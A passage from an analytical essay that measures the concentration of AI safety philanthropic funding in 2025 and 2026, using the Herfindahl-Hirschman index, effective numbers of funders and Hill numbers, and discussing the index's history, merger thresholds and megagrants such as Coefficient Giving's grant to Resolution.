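| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.1060 | 0.0112 |
| SFF | 35 | 0.0618 | 0.0038 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.0530 | 0.0028 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 0.0265 | 0.0007 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 0.0177 | 0.0003 |
| Manifund | 6 | 0.0106 | 0.0001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.0021 | 0.0000 |
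| **Total** | **566.2** | **1** | **0.5408** |

The last digits don't add up exactly because of rounding. The HHI is 0.541 for 2025 and 0.330 for the 2026 forecasts.

Because the index squares each funder's share, a funder with ten times another's share adds a hundred times as much to the index. Coefficient accounts for 96 percent of the 2025 value and 88 percent of the 2026 value, so one very large grant from Coefficient can move the index visibly. AISTOF adds 0.0007. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019) warn in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* that the HHI can miss the influence of small firms that keep large ones in check.

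Lawyers and regulators usually write the shares as percentages before squaring them. A field with only one funder then scores 100², or 10,000, so the scale runs from 0 to 10,000 instead of 0 to 1. On that scale the HHI is 5,408 for 2025 and 3,297 for 2026. Adajar and colleagues repeat a legend that the larger scale caught on because American antitrust officials were frustrated by squaring fractions.

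### Where the index comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, in a book on power and foreign trade, to measure how concentrated countries' imports and exports were. He took the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Orris Herfindahl used the sum itself in his 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Rosenbluth, who had been a doctoral student at Columbia with Herfindahl, credited the index to Herfindahl in 1955.

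Rosenbluth later admitted the mistake in public, but the name remained in use. Other economists called it a Gini index, after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, whose coefficient measures inequality. Hirschman complained in a short 1964 note, *The Paternity of an Index*, that his index was named after either Gini, who hadn't invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it. It is unclear whether Herfindahl knew of Hirschman's earlier work. Adajar and colleagues write that he didn't, but *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post, reports that he mentioned Hirschman in a footnote.

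Hirschman's original version takes a square root, which gives 0.74 for 2025 and 0.57 for 2026, so people using different versions can report very different numbers for the same table. Most people now omit the root, including researchers who apply the index to a single nonprofit's income.

Economists have also objected that squaring is arbitrary. Adajar and colleagues answer with an example from ecology, where the statistician Edward Simpson proposed the same formula in 1949 to measure species diversity. It gives the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. Similarly, two dollars picked at random from the 2025 AI safety total have a 54 percent chance of coming from the same funder. For 2026 the chance is 33 percent. The shares are squared because two dollars are picked, and they would be cubed if three were picked.

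This makes the number easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that squares are the right weights for philanthropy. An alternative index, developed by Rosenbluth and later by Hall and Tideman, weights each share by the funder's rank, so smaller funders count for more. It equals 1 / (2 × Σ(rank × share) − 1). It falls 41 percent, from 0.43 for 2025 to 0.25 for 2026, while the HHI falls 39 percent, so the choice of squares hardly matters for comparing these two years. Adajar and colleagues found similar agreement when they tracked several indices in the market for the cholesterol drug Lipitor as it lost patent protection.

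### How the index combines number and inequality

Hirschman wanted an index for cases where concentration depends on "both unequal distribution and fewness". Some algebra separates the two.

Call the average amount per funder m, so the total is n × m. The variance v is the average squared distance from m, and it equals the average of the squared amounts minus m². The squared amounts therefore add up to n × (v + m²). Dividing by the square of the total, n² × m², gives the HHI:

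HHI = n(v + m²) / (n²m²) = (1 + v/m²) / n = (1 + CV²) / n

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the amounts divided by their average. It is 0 when all funders give the same amount, and the formula then reduces to 1/n.

For 2025, the average is $70.8 million and the standard deviation is $129.1 million, so the CV is 1.82. The HHI is (1 + 3.33) / 8, or 0.541. Anyone checking this in a spreadsheet needs the population standard deviation, which divides by n. The sample version, which divides by n − 1, would give an HHI of 0.600.

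The CV for 2026 is 1.81, almost the same as in 2025, but the number of funders rises from 8 to 13. The longer list seems to explain nearly all of the fall in the HHI. If the CV had stayed at its 2025 value, the HHI for 13 funders would have been 0.333.

But this result depends on how the table treats funders that gave nothing. Suppose the 2025 list includes the five later arrivals as zeros. The HHI is still 0.541, because zeros add nothing to the sum of squares. But n is now 13 in both years and the CV falls from 2.46 to 1.81, so the whole fall in the HHI seems to come from greater equality. The formula is correct with either list, so we can't use it alone to determine why the index fell.

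Removing rows from the 2026 forecast is a better test. Without the five new rows, the HHI would be 0.512 instead of 0.330, so new funders do account for most of the fall. The large new funders matter most. Removing the OpenAI Foundation alone would raise the HHI to 0.416, while removing both BlueDot and the GTR AI Safety Fund would raise it only to 0.337.

### What the index adds to the top-donor share

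If the largest funder's share s is at least half of the money, the HHI lies between s² and s² + (1 − s)². The largest funder contributes s², and the others add almost nothing if they are many and tiny. The others add the most, (1 − s)², when a single funder gives all the rest, because splitting an amount always lowers the sum of the squares.

When the top funder's share is below one half, the HHI is always below the upper limit. Reaching the limit would require a single other funder to hold all the remaining money, and that funder would then be larger than the top funder.

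| | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-donor share | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Lowest possible HHI | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Highest possible HHI | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Actual HHI | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Knowing that Coefficient gave 72 percent of the funding in 2025 already places that year's HHI within a range of 0.08, so computing it adds little. The range for 2026 is 0.21 wide, so computing the index can reveal much more about the other funders. If the top funder gives 54 percent, the HHI is 0.50 when one other funder gives the rest and 0.30 when forty funders split it equally.

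There is also an exact formula for where the HHI falls within its range:

HHI = s² + (1 − s)² × (HHI of the other funders)

The HHI of the other funders, with shares recalculated to exclude Coefficient, the largest funder, is 0.246 for 2025 and 0.180 for 2026. These would be the field's HHIs if Coefficient left and nobody else changed their giving. Funding would be much less concentrated, but there would also be far less of it.

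### Merging and regrouping rows

If two funders with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. If Schmidt Sciences had taken over AISTOF in 2025, the HHI would have risen by 2 × 0.0177 × 0.0265, or about 0.001, while the top-three share would not have changed. If Coefficient had taken over Longview instead, the HHI would have risen by 0.153, to 0.694.

Regrouping money by donor has a similar effect. Moskovitz's $29.03 million in the 2026 SFF round is counted in the SFF row. Moving it to Coefficient's row, where most of his AI safety money already is, raises that row to $1,029.03 million and lowers SFF's to $34.97 million. The total doesn't change, but the HHI rises from 0.330 to 0.346. Also moving the roughly $5 million he planned to give through Lightcone Commons would raise the HHI to 0.349.

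A full table of donors would not necessarily be more concentrated than the table of funders, because Coefficient's row includes money from other donors that would have to be taken out. If about $28 million of the row's $1 billion, or less than 3 percent, came from many small outside donors, removing it would cancel the effect of adding Moskovitz's SFF money. Outside donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's money across all causes in 2025, so their share of its AI safety giving could easily exceed 3 percent.

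The HHI also changes if one organization is split into several rows. Manifund adds two Coefficient funds together for 2025. Listing them separately would lower that year's HHI to 0.369, although the same organization runs both and the money may come largely from the same donors. The split might be defensible for someone interested in separate grant decisions, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what happens if Coefficient closes.

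### Missing money

Another $100 million in unrecorded small gifts in 2025 would lower the top-donor share by 15 percent and the HHI by 28 percent, from 0.541 to 0.391. The squared shares of the small gifts would add almost nothing to the index. If a single unknown funder had given the $100 million, the HHI would still fall, to 0.413.

The HHI remains informative when figures for the smallest firms are missing, which Adajar and colleagues count as an advantage, but only if the total is right. Nobody has an independent total for AI safety philanthropy. Leaving out the three smallest rows for 2025 gives an HHI of 0.540 with the correct total of $566.2 million, but 0.575 if the $17.2 million in those rows is also missing from the total.

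An error in the largest row matters too, and it can push the index in either direction:

| Change to the 2025 table | HHI |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.541 |
| Adding $100 million in small gifts | 0.391 |
| Adding $30 million for Astralis | 0.490 |
| Counting only $351 million for Coefficient | 0.501 |
| Adding $100 million in unlisted Coefficient grants | 0.597 |

Filling in the one blank, for Astralis, with a guessed amount changes the HHI by 0.05. A third decimal place is therefore useful for checking arithmetic, but it doesn't show how accurately the field's concentration is known. The fall in the HHI from 2025 to 2026 is more certain. If the 2026 figures are right, the 2025 data would have to be missing about $159 million in small gifts for that year's true HHI to be as low as 0.330.

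### Why merger thresholds don't apply to donors

Competition authorities use the HHI mainly to identify mergers that might let companies raise prices or otherwise weaken competition. In the United States, *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines describes a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800 on the 10,000-point scale. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence.

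These thresholds are still in force. After the administration changed in 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson told staff in a memo to keep using the 2023 text until the agencies revise it (*Merger Guidelines*, 2025). The Department of Justice confirmed the same, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a legal review of the third quarter of 2026, still uses the 2023 Guidelines to discuss a hospital merger.

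By the standard for company mergers, AI safety funding would count as highly concentrated in both 2025 and 2026, with HHIs of 5,408 and 3,297. Without Coefficient, the remaining twelve funders in the 2026 forecast would have an HHI of 1,804, just over the threshold. In 2025, a merger between Coefficient and any funder giving more than about $4 million would have raised the HHI by over 100 points. A Coefficient takeover of Manifund, which gave $6 million, would therefore have been presumed illegal under the same standard.

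But the authorities chose these numbers for companies that sell things. The best-known theoretical argument for the HHI assumes that firms sell identical products and that each firm chooses how much to produce expecting the others not to change their output. The industry's profits before fixed costs, as a fraction of its revenue, then equal the HHI divided by the price elasticity of demand. If a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2, and an HHI of 0.33 means that sellers keep about 16 percent of revenue as profit before fixed costs. Spiegel, in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Distribution of Social Surplus*, shows that in a broader range of models, a higher HHI goes with a larger gain for firms' owners relative to consumers' gain.

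Donors have no prices or profits to put into these formulas. If Coefficient had doubled its 2025 giving while other donors' giving stayed the same, the HHI would have risen from 0.541 to 0.710. Grantees might have become more dependent on Coefficient, but the field would have had $409 million more to spend.

The comparison with monopsony is closer, because a dominant funder can set terms for the groups that need its money. But the merger thresholds don't measure the problems people worry about in AI safety, such as a funder's blind spots or its sudden departure. Nobody appears to have established an HHI above which a field of grantees starts to suffer.

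The thresholds have changed even for companies. The authorities introduced a threshold of 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Five equal firms, which have an HHI of 2,000, were therefore below it only between 2010 and 2023. Adajar and colleagues describe the link between the HHI and market power as "equivocal". Firms in an industry with high fixed costs, for example, may need to charge well above their running costs just to break even.

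### What the index hides

The HHI depends only on the amounts, so it stays the same if funders swap places. If the OpenAI Foundation gave $1 billion in 2026 and Coefficient gave $250 million, the index would still be 0.330, but the field would be very different for a group that criticizes OpenAI. Astralis, for instance, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Anyone concerned about where the money comes from needs to look at the funders' names as well as the index.

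The calculation also treats every row as a separate funder, even if some funders coordinate. AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute. Contributing to the same pool doesn't make them a single funder, but the merger formula shows how much full coordination could affect the HHI. If AISTOF and Schmidt made all their 2026 decisions together, treating them as one funder would raise the HHI by less than 0.001. If Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation did so, it would rise from 0.330 to 0.476.

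A yearly HHI doesn't show whether the same funder leads each year. Suppose four funders give 60, 20, 10 and 10 in one year, and the first two swap places the next. The HHI is 0.42 in both years, although many grantees may have had to find a new main backer. Pooling the two years reveals the turnover, because the shares become 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent and the HHI falls to 0.34. In the AI safety table, Coefficient leads in both years and the pooled HHI is 0.37, just below the 0.38 that a field of average concentration would have if every funder's share had stayed the same.

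## Turning the index into an effective number of funders

The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the HHI. It converts the HHI, which most people find hard to interpret, into the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. For 2025 it is 1 / 0.5408, or 1.85, so AI safety funding was about as concentrated as a field with slightly fewer than two equal funders. For the 2026 forecasts it is 1 / 0.3297, or 3.03, which is about the concentration of a field with three equal funders.

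Those equal funders are hypothetical. In the 2026 forecast, Coefficient gives $1 billion and no other funder gives more than $250 million. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a guide to the version that political scientists use, explains that "effective" means "in effect". It warns that writers often turn the term into "the number of effective parties", which means something else. With funders, the same mistake would suggest that only three of the thirteen matter.

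### Why it suits comparisons

Suppose that in 2025 a second set of eight funders had given exactly the same amounts as the eight in the table. Every share would halve, so every squared share would fall to a quarter of its value, but there would be twice as many to add up. The HHI would therefore halve, from 0.541 to 0.270, and the effective number would double, from 1.85 to 3.70.

Other ways of rescaling the HHI lack this property. Political scientists used to subtract it from 1, which gives an index named after Douglas Rae. Dumont and Caulier point out in *The effective number of relevant parties* (2005) that this index doesn't double when the number of equal parties doubles. In the example above, it would rise only from 0.46 to 0.73.

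Adding a funder also changes the effective number roughly as one would expect. Another funder the size of Coefficient would have raised the 2025 figure from 1.85 to 2.79, while another the size of AISTOF would have raised it to only 1.95.

### Economists, political scientists and ecologists

The economist Morris Adelman proposed this reading of the HHI in 1969 and called the result a "numbers equivalent". Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, applied the same formula to parties' shares of votes or seats. They wanted to know whether having many parties makes a country unstable, so they needed a count that reflected each party's size. People already spoke of two-and-a-half-party systems, and Laakso and Taagepera suggested that Mexico, where one party was far larger than the rest, could be called a one-and-a-half-party system. They took the word "effective" partly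 from physics, where the effective value of an alternating current is the steady current that would deliver the same power.

In ecology, Mark Hill showed in 1973 that several common measures of species diversity belong to one family of effective numbers. Lou Jost argued in 2006 that ecologists should convert diversity indices into effective numbers before comparing places, largely because of the doubling property.

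### The Hill numbers

Hill's family has one formula, in which the analyst chooses a parameter q:

D(q) = (s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher q gives large funders more weight. At q = 0, every share becomes 1, so the formula counts the funders. At q = 2, it gives 1 divided by the HHI. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the top-donor share.

| q | What the number is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Increase |
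|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of funders | 8 | 13 | 63% |
| 1 | Entropy version | 2.80 | 4.92 | 76% |
| 2 | Effective number of funders (1 / HHI) | 1.85 | 3.03 | 64% |
| ∞ | 1 / top-donor share | 1.38 | 1.85 | 34% |

All four are averages of the same eight or thirteen figures, one for each funder. A funder's figure is the number of funders of its size that it would take to provide the whole total. In 2025 this was 1.38 for Coefficient, 9.4 for Longview and 472 for the Long-Term Future Fund. When each figure is weighted by the funder's share, the arithmetic mean always equals the number of funders, here 8. The geometric mean is 2.80 and the harmonic mean is 1.85. The fourth measure is the smallest figure, 1.38.

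The field looks less concentrated in 2026 at every value of q, not only the four in the table, because the concentration curves don't cross. The size of the improvement is much less certain, ranging from 34 to 76 percent in the table depending on q. Anyone who reports that funding has become "64 percent more diverse" should state that the figure uses q = 2.

### Working out the entropy version

The formula is undefined at q = 1 because its exponent becomes 1/0. But as q approaches 1, the result approaches a finite value that can be calculated from the entropy of the shares.

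Entropy measures how uncertain we are about where a randomly chosen dollar came from. If the dollar came from Coefficient, that is hardly a surprise, but a dollar from the Long-Term Future Fund is a big one. The surprise for each funder is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by its share, and the entropy is the average surprise. For 2025:

| Funder | Share | Surprise | Share × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
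| Coefficient Giving | 0.7224 | 0.325 | 0.235 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 0.1060 | 2.245 | 0.238 |
| SFF | 0.0618 | 2.784 | 0.172 |
| Macroscopic | 0.0530 | 2.938 | 0.156 |
| AISTOF | 0.0265 | 3.631 | 0.096 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 0.0177 | 4.036 | 0.071 |
| Manifund | 0.0106 | 4.547 | 0.048 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.0021 | 6.157 | 0.013 |
| **Entropy** | | | **1.029** |

The last step is to convert the entropy into an effective number of funders by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the entropy. The result is e^1.029, or 2.80. Eight equal funders would have an entropy of 2.079, and e^2.079 is 8.

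Longview contributes slightly more to the entropy than Coefficient does, whereas Coefficient alone makes up 96 percent of the HHI. The entropy version (q = 1) is therefore less dominated by the largest funder, but it depends much more on small gifts that nobody has recorded. If the 2025 table were missing $100 million, adding it would raise the entropy version from 2.8 to 7.3 if 100 people gave $1 million each, and to 10.3 if 1,000 people gave $100,000 each. The HHI version would be 2.56 in both cases, so an analyst could correct it without knowing how many small donors there were.

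The drawback is that the effective number hardly responds to small funders. *How Many Parties?* (Greene and Bevan, 2013) makes this complaint about the index's use in politics, arguing that it may lead researchers to see more stability than there is. In the 2026 forecast, if the five smallest funders all closed, the plain count would fall from 13 to 8 and the entropy version from 4.9 to 4.3, but the effective number would fall only from 3.03 to 2.86. One of the five, BlueDot, made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, so its closure would matter far more to people looking for a first small grant than the change in the index suggests.

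### Very different fields with the same value

Most of the criticism from political scientists is about how the measure handles the largest shares. Taagepera (2005), in *Conservation of balance in the size of parties*, compares two parliaments with 100 seats each. The five parties have 52, 18, 10, 10 and 10 seats in the first, and 38, 38, 21, 2 and 1 in the second. The effective number is 3.00 for both, although a single party controls the first parliament and two equal rivals lead the second. The five largest shares in the 2026 forecast are 54, 13, 11, 5 and 5 percent, so AI safety is much closer to the first parliament, but "about three effective funders" could easily suggest the second.

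Different funding splits can also give the same effective number of 2. This is the effective number when two funders give half each, and also when one funder gives 70 percent and nine others split the remaining 30 percent equally, because the index in the second case is 0.49 + 9 × 0.0333² = 0.50.

Such cases are common in politics. In *How We Count Counts*, Kline (2008) examined 329 postwar elections in 24 countries and found that one party won a majority of seats in 92 of them. The effective number of parties in those 92 parliaments ranged from about 1.5 to more than 3. In Japan it averaged 2.94 over 18 elections, although the Liberal Democratic Party won a majority in 11 of them.

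Dumont and Caulier consider this misleading, since a party with a majority can govern alone. They keep the formula but replace each party's share of seats with its voting power, which they measure by counting the majority coalitions that would lose their majority if that party left. A party with more than half of the seats has all the voting power, so the effective number is 1.

For AI safety, this method gives 1 in both 2025 and 2026, because Coefficient provides more than half of the money each year, so it wouldn't reflect the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation. It also assumes that a majority decides for everyone. This part of the criticism is much weaker for funders than for parties. A party with 54 percent of the seats can pass a law that all the others oppose, but Coefficient can't stop the other funders from spending their 46 percent.

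Both fields with an effective number of 2 risk losing their largest funder, who gives 50 percent of the money in one and 70 percent in the other.

### Adding or averaging in the largest share

Taagepera accepted in 1999 that the effective number is less useful when one party has a majority. Dumont and Caulier recount that he suggested also reporting 1 divided by the largest share in such cases, which falls below 2 only when one party has more than half. He thought the effective number alone would be enough for most purposes.

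Dunleavy and Boucek (2003), in *Constructing the number of parties*, averaged the two figures. They argued that changes in the effective number can mix real changes in competition with quirks of the arithmetic, and that the average behaves more predictably. Golosov (2009), in *The Effective Number of Parties*, proposed a new formula instead, because he found the usual scores unrealistically high when the largest party had a share above one half. His index adds up s / (s + s₁² − s²) for all parties, where s is each party's share and s₁ is the largest share, so the largest party always counts as 1.

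| | Two funders with 50% each | One with 70%, nine with 3.3% each | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 3.03 |
| 1 / top-donor share | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| Average of the two | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 2.44 |
| Golosov's index | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 2.27 |

Any of the last three rows distinguishes the two invented fields. For AI safety, though, 1 divided by the top-donor share adds no information beyond the share itself, and "54 percent" is easier to understand than "1.85". This reciprocal also overlaps a good deal with the effective number, as Taagepera acknowledges, because the largest share strongly affects both.

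The average keeps the doubling property, since both of its parts double. But a reader who sees 2.44 still can't tell how much of it comes from the largest funder and how much from the rest, which is the problem the average was meant to solve. Golosov's index lacks the doubling property. Adding an identical second set of funders in 2025 would raise it from 1.48 to 3.72, rather than double it to 2.95. For comparing years, it seems better to give the effective number and the top-donor share separately.

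Taagepera later preferred a different supplement, an index of balance. The index is −log(s₁) / log(n), where s₁ is the largest party's share and n is the number of parties. It runs from 0 when one party has almost everything to 1 when all are equal. The average was 0.49 across 510 elections in which more than two parties won seats. AI safety funding scores 0.16 for 2025 and 0.24 for 2026, so it is far more lopsided than the average parliament. None of the 31 parliaments with exactly eight parties had a party with as large a share as Coefficient's 72 percent.

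The index of balance requires an exact count of funders, which is harder to settle than the number of parties with seats in parliament, because anyone who gives $10,000 could count as a funder. Adding fifty such donors to the 2026 list would add only $500,000 and leave the effective number at 3.03, but it would lower the index of balance from 0.24 to 0.15.

### Why it doesn't count independent decisions

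The effective number of funders doesn't measure how independently they make decisions, so an effective number of 3 may not give an applicant three separate chances of getting a grant. Suppose three equal funders, whose effective number is 3, each have a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If they judge it independently, all three will reject it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same adviser, all three will reject it half of the time.

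Political scientists face a similar problem when counting parties that are close allies. *How many political parties are there, really?* (2012) describes a method for merging parties into ideological blocs, which reduces the five Czech parties it considers to four blocs. Canada's four parties become three blocs when the method places them on a single political scale, but remain four when it uses two scales. The effective number of funders also depends on which connections between them count.

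The clearest connection between funders is a shared donor. Moving Moskovitz's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's row lowers the 2026 effective number from 3.03 to 2.87. A much broader grouping could also combine funders that share evaluators, advisers or grant money. Coefficient, SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund would then form one group, and AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund another. This would reduce the thirteen rows to seven but lower the effective number only to 2.47. The broader grouping also exaggerates how closely these funders are tied, since Tallinn provides more than half of the money in SFF's main round and does not need Coefficient's approval.

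The fall is small because Coefficient is already large and most of the funders connected to it are small. Treating the two largest funders, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, as one would lower the effective number to 2.10.

Shared information is harder to measure. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post announcing a public database for funders, says that every funder has to research the same organizations from scratch, while experienced grantmakers share their real opinions only in private. The post is promoting a remedy, so it may overstate the duplication. If it is right, newer funders may be more independent than they would like, while established ones may already know each other's opinions. A shared database would save work, but it could spread a mistaken assessment to everyone who uses it.

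People also take their judgement with them when they change jobs. According to Manifund, Michael Belinsky led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is new in the 2026 table, but some of the judgement behind its grants may come from people who already worked in the field.

Decisions can also move from one funder to another while the money still comes from the same source. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its program for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Applicants now need to convince BlueDot instead of Coefficient, but the program could still lose its funding if Coefficient stopped giving.

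## Handling single very large grants

A *megagrant* is a single grant large enough to visibly change the field's yearly funding total or its concentration index. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the research nonprofit Resolution, which Resolution announced in July 2026, changes both. It is about 90 times the average of the 232 grants that Manifund counts for Coefficient in 2025, and it makes up 9 percent of the field's forecast total for 2026.

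### What Coefficient promised Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They want to have, before anyone builds an advanced AI system, principled reasons to expect that it will behave safely. They plan to automate much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power. In its launch post, Resolution said it hoped to raise $100–150 million initially.

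A few weeks later it had slightly more than that. Pirate Wires (2026), which reported the announcement on 10 July, noted that a round of this size normally comes from venture capital, not a donor. According to Resolution, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. Coefficient is the only initial funder. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, so Resolution may itself appear as a funder in tables like Manifund's.

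Neither Resolution nor Coefficient has published how many years the money is meant to last. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, but this hiring goal doesn't establish when the grant ends. The calculations below therefore assign the whole promise to 2026 and set aside how to treat conditional and multi-year promises.

| 2026 forecast | Coefficient's row ($ million) | Top-donor share | HHI | Effective number of funders |
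|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the whole grant | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.330 | 3.03 |
| With the base only | 948 | 52.7% | 0.318 | 3.15 |
| Without the grant | 840 | 49.6% | 0.292 | 3.42 |

The first version describes what Coefficient has promised and treats the $52 million as if Resolution were certain to meet the conditions. That assumption may prove right, since Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months.

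The base-only version excludes money that depends on those conditions, but it applies a stricter standard to Resolution than to anyone else. Several other rows also include money that may never arrive, such as Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million, so trimming only Coefficient's row makes the field look less concentrated than a consistent rule would.

Leaving the grant out measures how concentrated the rest of the field's funding is. If Coefficient had turned Resolution down, the field's index would have been 0.292 only if Coefficient had then kept the $160 million. If it had given the money to other AI safety groups, the index would still be 0.330. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, so it might have struggled to place the same amount in smaller grants. The index would probably have been somewhere between the two figures.

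Whether Coefficient provides a majority of the field's money depends on this one grant. The other twelve funders are expected to give $852 million. Without the Resolution grant, Coefficient's total would be $12 million less than that. The comparison with 2025 depends much less on the grant, because the HHI was 0.541 that year and all three versions for 2026 are far below it.

All of this assumes that the $1 billion in Coefficient's row includes the grant. Coefficient doesn't say so explicitly, but the figure almost certainly includes it, because Coefficient describes the grant in the same post as its plan to commit over $1 billion this year. If the grant were in addition to the $1 billion, the top-donor share would be 57.7 percent and the HHI 0.365.

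### When a larger gift raises the HHI

Removing a Coefficient grant lowers the HHI, but removing a grant from most other funders would raise it. The HHI is the chance that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder. If a funder with share s gives one more dollar, that dollar has a chance of s of matching a dollar already in the field, while the existing dollars match each other with a chance equal to the HHI. The new dollar therefore raises the HHI only if s is larger than the HHI.

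The algebra gives the same answer. Call the total T and the sum of the squared amounts Q, so that the HHI is Q / T². If a funder who gives x adds a small amount d, Q grows by about 2xd and T² grows by about 2Td. The fraction rises if its top grows by a larger proportion than its bottom:

2xd / Q > 2Td / T²

Multiplying both sides by Q / (2dT) turns this into

x / T > Q / T²

A small extra grant raises the HHI only if the funder's existing share of total funding exceeds the current HHI.

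In 2025 Coefficient had a share of 0.72 and the HHI was 0.54. Longview came next with a share of 0.11, which was below the HHI, so Coefficient was the only funder on the list that could have raised concentration by giving a little more. The same holds for 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation's share is 0.13 and the HHI is 0.33. In more balanced fields, several funders can have shares above the HHI. If three funders give 45, 45 and 10 percent of the total, the HHI is 0.415 and an extra dollar from either of the first two would raise it.

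How much the HHI changes depends on how far the funder is from the line. Another $10 million from Coefficient in 2025 would have raised the HHI by 0.006, while the same amount would have lowered it by 0.015 if it came from Longview and by 0.018 if it came from a new funder. So if Coefficient and a new funder had each added $10 million, funding would have become less concentrated.

Who gives a grant can matter more than how large it is. If Resolution's $160 million had come from Longview instead of Coefficient, the HHI for 2026 would be 0.270 instead of 0.330, with no change in the field's total or Resolution's budget. If a new funder had given it, the HHI would be 0.251.

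### The turning point for a newcomer

The rule covers small amounts. A large gift changes the giver's own share along the way, and a newcomer who gives enough will eventually cross the line. If the other funders' amounts stay fixed, the HHI is lowest when the newcomer gives

(sum of the other funders' squared amounts) / (sum of the other funders' amounts)

For 2025, the HHI is lowest when the newcomer gives 173,368 / 566.2, or about $306 million. At that point the newcomer's share and the HHI are both 0.351, and every further dollar from the newcomer raises the index.

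| Newcomer's gift in 2025 ($ million) | Top-donor share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.541 |
| 100 | 61.4% | 0.413 |
| 306 | 46.9% | 0.351 |
| 409 | 41.9% | 0.358 |
| 1,000 | 63.8% | 0.478 |
| 1,334 | 70.2% | 0.541 |

As the newcomer's giving increases from $306 million to $409 million, the top-donor share keeps falling but the HHI rises, because the newcomer is catching up with Coefficient while moving further ahead of the seven smaller funders. Above $409 million, the newcomer is the top donor and both measures rise. The HHI would return to its starting value when the newcomer's giving reached about $1.33 billion, and the field would then have more than three times its original funding.

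The OpenAI Foundation is the closest thing to such a newcomer. If the other rows match their 2026 forecasts, its turning point is about $667 million, above the $250 million Manifund expects it to give. Manifund cites a report that the foundation has announced $815 million in commitments, but those cover all its programs, including the search for cures for diseases. For now, more AI safety money from the foundation would make the field's funding less concentrated.

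The rule could face a much larger test if Resolution's first research goes well, because Resolution then wants to raise at least ten times its initial target, or at least $1 billion, which it hopes to get from a mixture of sources. Adding a $1 billion grant from Coefficient to the 2026 forecast would raise the HHI to 0.508. If a single new donor gave the grant instead, the HHI would fall to 0.262, even though two funders would then each provide 35 percent of the total. In both cases $1 billion would go to one organization, but an index of funders doesn't measure concentration among recipients.

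### How one month can change the result

Very large grants also make an index sensitive to the table's start and end dates. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than the $351 million it committed to the same kinds of safety work in all of 2025. Resolution announced its grant in July, so the August figure probably doesn't include it.

Nobody publishes monthly figures for most of the other funders, so this estimate assumes that the other twelve gave at an even rate throughout 2026. They would then have given $71 million in August, when Coefficient's share would be 83 percent and the HHI 0.70. For the other eleven months together, Coefficient's share would be 45 percent and the HHI 0.26. The full-year HHI of 0.33 is therefore a poor summary of either period.

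A calendar year hides this problem only because August falls near the middle of it. Many organizations use a financial year that ends in June. A table for the twelve months to June 2026 would leave out both the July announcement and the August commitments, and the next year's table would include both. Readers might then see a sharp rise in concentration that came from two months of grantmaking. Anyone comparing two periods should check whether moving the boundary by a month or two would reverse the result.

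### The OpenAI grant of 2017

The field received its first megagrant in March 2017, when the field was much smaller. Open Philanthropy (2017), as Coefficient was then called, announced $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. To explain why the grant was so much larger than its others in this area, Open Philanthropy said it hoped to gain mainly from a partnership with OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.

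A month earlier, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) had estimated that the whole field spent $6.56 million in 2016 and would spend $10.5 million in 2017. The grant was 4.6 times the 2016 total and nearly three times the 2017 forecast. A grant in the same proportion to the 2026 forecast would be more than $5 billion.

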